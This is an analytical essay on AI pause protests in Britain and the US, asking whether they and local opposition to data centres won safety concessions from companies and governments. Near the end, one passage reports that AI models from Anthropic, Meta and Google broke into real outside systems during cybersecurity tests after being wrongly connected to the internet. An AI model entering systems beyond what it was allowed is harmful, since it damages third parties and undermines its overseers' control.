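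A demand for a pause has also become less unusual. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writing in September 2026 that "We must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. Slowing down is a weaker demand than stopping, but a pause group looks less extreme when the head of a company it targets calls for a slowdown. Any benefit milder groups got from the contrast probably shrinks as a result.

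### How many people turn up?

The first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). By early 2025, the largest had drawn fewer than 50 people, according to PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026).

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports a peak crowd of about 300, and gives Pull the Plug's count of 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. These figures can both be right, because people came and went. A participant writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands", which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

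In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, though far fewer have marched. Foot attributes the sign-ups to news of AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade.

Irreplaceable's national walkout on 20 October included rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people took part outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If every city had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200, though turnout elsewhere may have been very different. One of the San Francisco speakers, Max Blair, was an organiser with another group, Stop the AI Race.

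Estimates for PauseAI's march to Downing Street on 21 November also vary. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported hundreds of marchers. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives about 1,000 and says PauseAI described the march as its largest so far. Mills also reports that hundreds joined a march on 5 December organised by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion. Some of their placards called for stopping AI, but Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for regulation and democratic oversight, so not everyone there should be counted as a supporter of a pause.

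How fast the movement seems to be growing depends on which November estimate is used. If attendance rose from 300 to 1,000 in just under nine months, it doubled about every five months. If the true November figure was 500, it took about a year to double. Miller had earlier described a doubling time of roughly seven months, but accepted when questioned that this should not be taken as precise. The February count also included Pull the Plug's supporters, whereas PauseAI organised the November march.

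If turnout doubled every seven months, it would take nearly six years to grow from 1,000 marchers to a million. Miller's scenario for a million-person march relies on a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner, and he puts the chance of such a warning at about 30%.

New kinds of people have joined the protests, and an official should learn more from their presence than from another appearance by the usual activists. Transformer's reporter met illustrators and a musician at the February march, along with people who had not been following the week's biggest AI story. But many were worried about art, water use or jobs. An official could reasonably conclude that discontent with AI was spreading without concluding that these people would vote for a pause.

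### What could the protests cost a target?

Pause protests have stopped very little work. The three London marches in 2026 took place on Saturdays, when most offices are quiet. The February march briefly held up traffic on a main road, which inconvenienced drivers more than AI companies. The October walkout was on a Tuesday, but a student or nurse who walks out disrupts a school or hospital. A walkout would directly harm an AI company only if its own staff joined.

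Stop AI's blockades are the exception, since employees may have had to wait or use another door. Interrupting an event is even less disruptive. Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* describes how a Pull the Plug protester halted a panel in London in September 2026. The panel's speakers and audience lost time.

Security is a more tangible burden. In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted the new leader of Stop AI and said he no longer believed in nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the authorities and AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) reports that Stop AI members knew of no specific threat.

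The lockdown disrupted OpenAI, but the cause was fear of one person, and no protest was under way. It also gave the company no reason to concede anything to moderates, because agreeing to outside safety tests would not have helped its security staff find that person or learn what he intended. Guards and police were the obvious response, as they are to any danger that moderates can't reduce.

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure. In 2025, a handful of protesters tried to cause it through hunger strikes. Reichstadter, who had by then left Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come back every day and be "actually annoying".

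Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded. The striker bears nearly all of the suffering in a hunger strike. The target loses something only if customers, employees or officials blame it, and there is no good evidence that many did. Outlets including the *Wall Street Journal* also covered the February march, but customers who read about a protest don't necessarily stop using the product.

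AI companies may be more vulnerable through their employees, because experienced researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Irreplaceable's page quotes Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, calling for AI development to slow down. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. But the order of events suggests that the researchers helped the protesters more than the protesters helped them. Miller told Foot that many new members joined after Coxon's warning, and nothing in that account suggests that a protest prompted Coxon to resign.

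A protest could also make recruitment easier for the companies if staff who feel under attack become more loyal. Critics of an OpenAI blockade feared something like this. So even the direction of the effect on employees is uncertain.

The share price falls that King and Soule found are the best available comparison for the cost to investors, but they imply an implausibly large figure. At an AI company worth $1 trillion, similar falls would mean a loss of $3 billion to $10 billion from a protest by a few dozen people. King and Soule found smaller falls at companies already in the news, as leading AI companies are every day. Investors who already know that some people want AI development to stop will learn little from another march.

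Protesters have taken up some politicians' time. In December 2025, Parliament held a debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The group also sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes three MPs used the group's notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that PauseAI had proposed to a cybersecurity bill. Two MPs, one peer and four or five staff attended a screening in Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill.

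The best-documented effect is that some politicians gave up their time, but this looks more like persuasion than pressure, because most of them already sympathised or were willing to listen.

An elected government should fear losing votes more than any other harm from protests, but PauseAI UK cannot yet threaten many. In 2026 Miller counted about 100 volunteers who would fairly reliably turn up when asked, and the UK has 650 constituencies. Even if each of 1,000 marchers eventually moved 12 votes, as the basic Tea Party estimate implied, that would average about 18 votes per constituency.

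Miller's goal is 10,000 dedicated volunteers, enough for about 15 in each constituency to write to their MP and ask for meetings. He sees roughly a 20% chance of reaching it before AI transforms society, at the current level of funding. Larger organisations could supply voters sooner. Irreplaceable lists the trade union National Nurses United and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen among the partners for its walkout. But a union listed as a partner has not promised to make AI the issue its members vote on.

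Public opinion could matter more than the marchers. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. This suggests that a government could gain some goodwill by regulating, but it doesn't suggest that refusing a pause would lose many votes.

### How large are these costs for a leading lab?

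Suppose a leading AI company has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The table shows what a year of protest might cost it under invented but fairly generous assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Loss | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked work | 500 employees each lose two hours, at $500 an hour | $0.5 million | 0.001% |
| Security | 20 extra guards at $250,000 a year each | $5 million | 0.01% |
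| Recruitment | Ten researchers leave, at $10 million each to replace | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Reputation | Customers providing one dollar in 500 of revenue leave | $100 million | 0.2% |

The total is about $206 million, or 0.4% of revenue. Nearly all of it comes from the two losses for which there is no good evidence. The losses that have probably occurred, a few lost hours and some extra security, come to about 0.01% of revenue. The documented costs would matter much to such a company only if these figures were too low by a factor of ten or more.

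The protests have been harder on the protesters, relative to their resources. Members of Stop AI faced prosecution for blocking OpenAI's doors, and the hunger strikers risked their health. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year, and in early 2026 it had no secure funding beyond June.

Ties to radical rhetoric can hurt moderate groups too. The Center for AI Safety had organised a statement on extinction risk that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported. In 2025 it hired a podcast host as its director of public engagement, but soon parted ways with him after people learned that he had once called for burning down AI labs. An organisation that needs to work with companies and officials can't risk being associated with such a remark, even one made before it hired the person.

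### Why a pause costs so much more than testing

Protests could still win a concession if it is cheap enough. Suppose the same company believes that wider opposition to AI could cost it $1 billion. The table applies the earlier cost comparison to four possible concessions, again with invented figures.

| Concession | Assumed cost | Smallest reduction in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Saying it would pause if every rival did | $100,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
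| Publishing safety plans and test results | $5 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| Letting outsiders test models before release | $50 million | 5 percentage points |
| Pausing alone for six months | $10 billion | No reduction would be enough |

The $10 billion figure assumes that the company loses a fifth of a year's revenue. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but if it paused alone, customers would leave for rivals with better models. PauseAI therefore asks for a global agreement. If all companies paused and this one lost only $1 billion, it would at best break even, and only if escalation were otherwise certain and the pause were certain to prevent it.

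On these figures, a pause movement that poses a modest threat could help moderates win disclosure or testing long before it could win a pause. This would be a positive radical flank effect. But a company may accept outside tests for its own reasons, such as finding dangerous faults early or reassuring customers. If it would have agreed without the protests, they did not cause the concession.

Companies may also expect these cheaper demands to cost more than they appear to. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and undergo annual audits. Several leading AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies may have worried less about paying for audits than about lawsuits or the stricter laws that might follow.

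The cost to governments also depends on what protesters demand. Miller argues that Britain has unusual influence over AI because it is home to Google DeepMind and to large offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The presence of these companies also means that Britain would have more investment and tax revenue to lose if it imposed a pause alone. A testing requirement would put much less of that money at risk.

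The most promising example of an easy concession involves Google DeepMind. *Time* reported in August 2025 that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. PauseAI published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

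The letter may have helped. It took little to organise, and it came from people who could embarrass the company or vote for stricter rules. But the only evidence that it helped is the timing, and the institute may have been negotiating for access anyway. It would also be an odd example of a radical flank effect, since PauseAI's demand in that campaign was moderate, asking the company to keep a promise it had already made, and PauseAI put pressure on the company directly.

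PauseAI UK now campaigns for other modest measures. It wants the AI Security Institute to receive reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and it wants a law making developers liable for harm. Miller says such policies would improve safety and increase the group's influence. He is glad that the name PauseAI commits the group to a larger demand, because it has strong short-term incentives to weaken that demand.

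That commitment protects the group's aims, but it gives companies less reason to offer small concessions. A food company that promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens can expect the campaign against it to end. At the February march, the main demand was that AI companies' chief executives support a pause in principle, if everyone else paused too and independent auditors verified it. PauseAI (2026) acknowledged that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he would, and counted this as "one down, two to go" in its invitation to the march. The protesters still marched past Google's offices and heard a speech outside Google DeepMind's headquarters.

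## Has the wider backlash against AI won concessions for moderates?

Pause protests have done AI companies very little harm, but other opponents of AI did them far more in 2026. Local campaigns in the United States held up data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, and threats against executives led companies to tighten their security. If the preemption account applies to AI, groups that ask for milder measures such as safety testing should have gained from this, because companies and governments had more damaging opponents to worry about.

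But a company that agrees to safety tests gets little in return if the people blocking its data centres don't care about them.

### What local opposition cost

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which need a lot of electricity, water and land. Residents often object that they will have to pay for new power lines. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. In the same months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026).

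TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter, and Entrepreneur gives those for 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports third-quarter figures from a different tracker, Relae.

| Period | Tracker | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
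| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | 16 stopped | $64 billion |

Relae left out delays, so the fall from 45 projects to 16 doesn't mean opposition weakened. By its count, opponents had stopped only seven projects in the same quarter of 2025. But the number of opposition groups leveled off. Data Center Watch found 843 in the second quarter, ten more than in the first, although its lead analyst said new ones were still emerging.

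These sums are planned investment, not losses. Entrepreneur reports that 20 projects were cancelled in the first quarter, which suggests that most of the 75 were only delayed. Developers can also sometimes build elsewhere. If a year's delay costs a developer 5% of a project's value, delaying $130 billion of projects by a year would cost $6.5 billion. That is about 30 times the $206 million that a year of pause protests might cost one leading company on the generous assumptions used earlier, though the $6.5 billion would be spread across many companies.

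Local opponents have this power because a developer can't build without permits, and the officials who grant permits answer to residents. Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

On 3 November, residents also voted directly on data centres, siding against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

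Whether politicians lost office over data centres is less clear. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections, though candidates in both parties were paying more attention to it. After the November vote, Planetizen's summary of a Daily Yonder report described the effect of local data centres in rural counties as mixed.

### What officials and companies offered, and to whom

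On 4 June, New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, lasting one year, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Campaigners then complained, in the petition *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, that Governor Kathy Hochul was hesitating to sign it and had suggested leaving the matter to municipalities.

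On 14 July, Hochul ordered her own halt, pausing environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Fifty megawatts can supply roughly 40,000 American homes. Hochul said the state would use the time to write rules addressing rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources, according to King's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

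Hochul had good reason to expect trouble if she refused. Both votes in the legislature narrowly exceeded the two-thirds of members needed to override a veto, and the state would elect a governor in November. Acting by executive order also let her administration start designing the rules itself, whereas the bill would put new obligations into several state laws. So the order may well have been a preemptive concession.

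Even so, the order is a poor example of a radical flank effect. The campaigners who got the one-year pause they wanted had applied the pressure themselves. The order also protected residents and electricity customers in general, and contained nothing for groups worried about what AI models might do.

Other states are a better place to look for a flank effect, because some opponents of data centres there want developers to pay for their own power while others want a ban. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres, and a county in Kentucky has banned them permanently. A state that makes developers pay for new power lines might be trying to satisfy enough voters to avoid a ban. Data Center Watch reports that states have considered or adopted rules of this kind, but its counts don't show whether states with stronger campaigns for a ban did more to protect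 bill payers.

Many local governments acted before anyone had proposed a data centre. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium until 2031 because of its limited water supply. These officials resemble Baron's firms, which change their practices before an activist targets them. But those firms give up some of their own profit, while the cost of blocking a data centre falls mainly on the developer. Council members may also simply share their neighbours' opposition to data centres.

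The companies' own offers dealt with the same practical complaints. Some developers have planned on-site power stations to rely less on the public grid, and operators have promoted cooling systems that use less water. TechSpot reports that such plans can create more opposition, especially when a site would burn natural gas.

AI companies have also fought the backlash, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections, according to Entrepreneur. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers are contesting local opposition and have won some of these disputes. President Trump dismissed the opposition as a "China PR thing", a claim that experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated.

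### How companies responded to attacks and threats

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who they say was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity. By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising and had led to several security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

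Activist groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejected all violence, intimidation and harassment, and wished Altman and his family safety. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI, said violence had no place in the debate, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

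OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, criticised people who warn about AI, saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", according to Gizmodo. This places part of the blame for the attack on people who had only made an argument. If officials and voters come to agree with him, a company will find it harder to deal with safety groups, because its own supporters may think it is rewarding the people who provoked the attack.

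In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. In a 2025 podcast, a security manager described how a contractor, Samdesk, had warned the company that a protest would start an hour early, which gave it time to send an executive to a hotel's service entrance. Another said the goal was to start predicting and preventing threats instead of just reacting to them.

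A job posting from August 2026 was for an intelligence specialist who would investigate threats including terrorism, crime and activism. Anthropic has also reported people to the police, including a man who had sent its model Claude messages about having a gun and targeting the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy.

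Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026) reports that the company rejects the allegations. But in July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to notice escalation early, so it acknowledges monitoring people it considers dangerous. It is unclear how far it also monitors people who have only organised or attended lawful protests. The podcast shows that it followed the timing of at least one protest, which it could do without keeping files on the protesters.

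Security was the obvious response to a danger that moderates couldn't reduce, as it was in OpenAI's 2025 lockdown. It is also cheap. Boguslaw gives the specialist's salary as $180,000 to $230,000, whereas publishing safety plans and test results was assumed earlier to cost $5 million.

Other forms of repression may follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Boguslaw fears that the designation would help companies persuade federal agencies to treat lawful opponents as extremists. That hasn't happened. If it did, it would partly repeat the treatment of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, whose open organisers received much of the punishment.

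AI companies' need for protection has given some leverage to people with no position on AI safety. Security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose union said they earned $22 an hour, authorised a strike over stalled pay talks in late summer. Anthropic advised its staff to work from home. The guards could disrupt Anthropic's work because the company relied on them, and a pay rise would have ended the disruption.

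### Did AI safety groups gain anything?

Several proposals in late 2026 gave safety groups at least part of what they wanted. On 16 October, Politico published one of them, a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

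If Anthropic hoped to head something off, it was probably the stricter laws that moderate safety groups and their allies in Congress were asking for. A weak bill would then be a concession made to avoid giving moderates more, much like the voluntary measures firms use to keep regulators away. It could also have been a sincere attempt to pass something a divided Congress would accept. The bill's terms are compatible with both motives.

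The moderates did win a small change to it. After they objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company gave up very little by making this promise, and the moderates' public criticism is enough to explain it.

Another possible concession came on 9 November, when six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

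A modest threat could win this kind of concession, because a company can sign such a pledge and decide later what is appropriate. But a company could also sign without feeling threatened. Google and Meta did not sign, although they build data centres and face the same unfriendly public as the companies that did. The backlash alone therefore can't explain which companies signed.

By December, members of the US Congress had put forward three stricter proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they would require of companies.

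- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

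Moderates would gain a lot if any of these passed, and the power to limit the growth of capabilities comes fairly close to what pause groups want. None is law, so companies have not yet had to give up anything. A sponsor who already favours regulation is not conceding by writing a bill, but members who dislike the bill would be conceding if they voted for it, perhaps because they expected something worse otherwise.

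On 30 November, nine days after PauseAI marched to Downing Street, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Groups that have spent years warning about loss of control could reasonably count this as progress.

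The speech was also an easy concession to make, because it bound no company. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Moderates may therefore have gained a prominent supporter while waiting longer for a law.

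Burnham's stated reason was that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, which is a fear of the technology rather than of protesters. A march of at most about 1,000 people nine days earlier may have encouraged the speech, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because governments usually plan a diplomatic initiative of that size more than nine days ahead.

None of these proposals shows that its authors feared escalation by radicals, but the public terms of a bill or pledge might not reveal that fear.

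### What else could explain them?

The order of events does little to show what prompted the proposals, because so much happened in the same few months. The proposals followed the attack on Altman's home and the first large wave of data centre cancellations. They also followed a series of break-ins by AI models, a public warning from a departing Anthropic researcher and a midterm campaign in which AI was unpopular.

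The break-ins are a strong rival explanation, because officials could see from them, without any protest, that something had gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems.

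Parts of the later proposals fit this explanation. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, a description that fits a break-in quite closely. The Paris Call's shared alerts would help companies learn of one another's accidents. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed such incidents. PauseAI UK had also asked for liability and for better reporting of AI cyberattacks, so the incidents may have helped its proposals more than its marches did.

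Expert warnings probably mattered too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in September that much of the backlash had concerned tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. That began to change when Jacob Coxon warned, on leaving Anthropic, that AI could kill humanity. The company's head of alignment science, who still worked there, agreed. Burnham's speech raised a similar concern, so persuasion explains the speech at least as well as pressure does.

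Voters had become hostile to AI in general. In an NBC News poll that Fortune (2026) reported in April, 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Senator Josh Hawley told *The Wall Street Journal* that people felt "under siege". Politicians could respond to that mood by supporting safety laws, but the clearest electoral responses concerned data centres. After the midterms, some incoming Democratic leaders in the House called for a national moratorium on building them.

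Self-interest best explains some of the companies' milder promises. A single federal law would spare developers from following different rules in each state, and outside tests can reassure customers. Companies that have warned about AI for years also have a reputation to protect. In an open letter, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of the dangers of AI. The letter did not satisfy the consumer group Public Citizen, which called it hypocrisy from an industry that had spent years trying to block regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

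In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "a big problem" and blamed a lack of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry. That belief gives him a reason to reassure the public even if he expects no escalation. But he was writing about trust in general, so we can't infer from this why Anthropic wrote its bill or signed the Paris Call.

The events probably had fairly different causes. Votes and local costs best explain the data centre halts, the break-ins best explain the European investigations, and expert warnings plausibly explain Burnham's speech. Preemption may have contributed to any of them, but it isn't needed to explain the evidence.

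### Can anger about bills win safety rules?

The pressure over electricity and water is real, but companies can relieve it without meeting safety groups' demands, which makes it harder for those groups to use. Suppose a developer expects to lose $1 billion from local opposition. Spending $200 million on power lines and water supplies would reduce that expected loss to $400 million, leaving the developer $400 million better off overall. Outside safety tests might cost only $50 million, but if they changed no residents' minds, the developer would spend that money and still face the full $1 billion loss.

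In the notation used earlier, L is large but p and q are equal, so even a cheap concession on safety isn't worthwhile.

An alliance, perhaps built on Irreplaceable's coalition, could change that. If local groups refused to drop their objections until a company accepted outside tests, testing would become a condition of building. But a resident who gets a promise of lower bills has little reason to keep fighting over model evaluations. A zoning board may also lack the legal power to reject a building because of what the software inside might do.

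Legislatures have more freedom to combine the issues. A member who wants votes from opponents of data centres and support from safety groups could put both sets of demands in one bill. Companies might then accept testing to avoid a national moratorium on data centre construction, which would be much closer to the preemption account. No such bargain has taken shape yet, because the three proposals in Congress cover AI models and not the construction that recent calls for a moratorium aim to stop.

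Pause groups could benefit from data centre halts without striking any bargain. Companies need more computers to train larger models and serve more users, and TechSpot describes local opposition as a growing constraint on AI expansion. If the delays slow development, local residents will have unintentionally given pause advocates some of what they want. But a halt in one county or state may achieve very little, because developers can move to another. Only a wide moratorium would leave them few places to build within the country, and they could still build abroad.

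### Could anyone call off the opposition?

AI safety groups would find it hard to promise a company that protests against data centres would ease, because the movement behind them has 843 groups in 49 states and no central leadership. An agreement with a group in Ohio would not bind another in Texas, and most of the groups have no reason to take instructions from an organisation that lobbies about the risk of human extinction.

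Even opposition with wide support can focus on a single local project. During the second quarter, a petition against one project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures, over a third of all those Data Center Watch counted on Change.org. That project's developer might want to negotiate with the project's opponents, but it would gain nothing from negotiating with PauseAI.

Safety groups have even less influence over a lone attacker. PauseAI says the man accused of attacking Altman's home joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Fortune reports that none explicitly called for violence, although one was flagged as ambiguous. According to KRDO, Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

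Stop AI's rule may have kept talk of violence off its forum, but it gave the group no control over what he did elsewhere. Forum moderators can report a worrying message, and both groups can make clear that they won't welcome violent people. But neither group can promise a company that an attack won't happen, because neither knows who might be planning one.

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, argues that the group gives people "a peaceful, democratic path to act on concerns about AI". Martin Luther King made a similar argument about nonviolent protest in Birmingham. Fournes's claim may be true for many frightened people, and if a government believed it, that government would have a reason to listen to peaceful groups. The accused man had found that path and allegedly turned to violence anyway, but nobody can count the people who found it and did not turn to violence.
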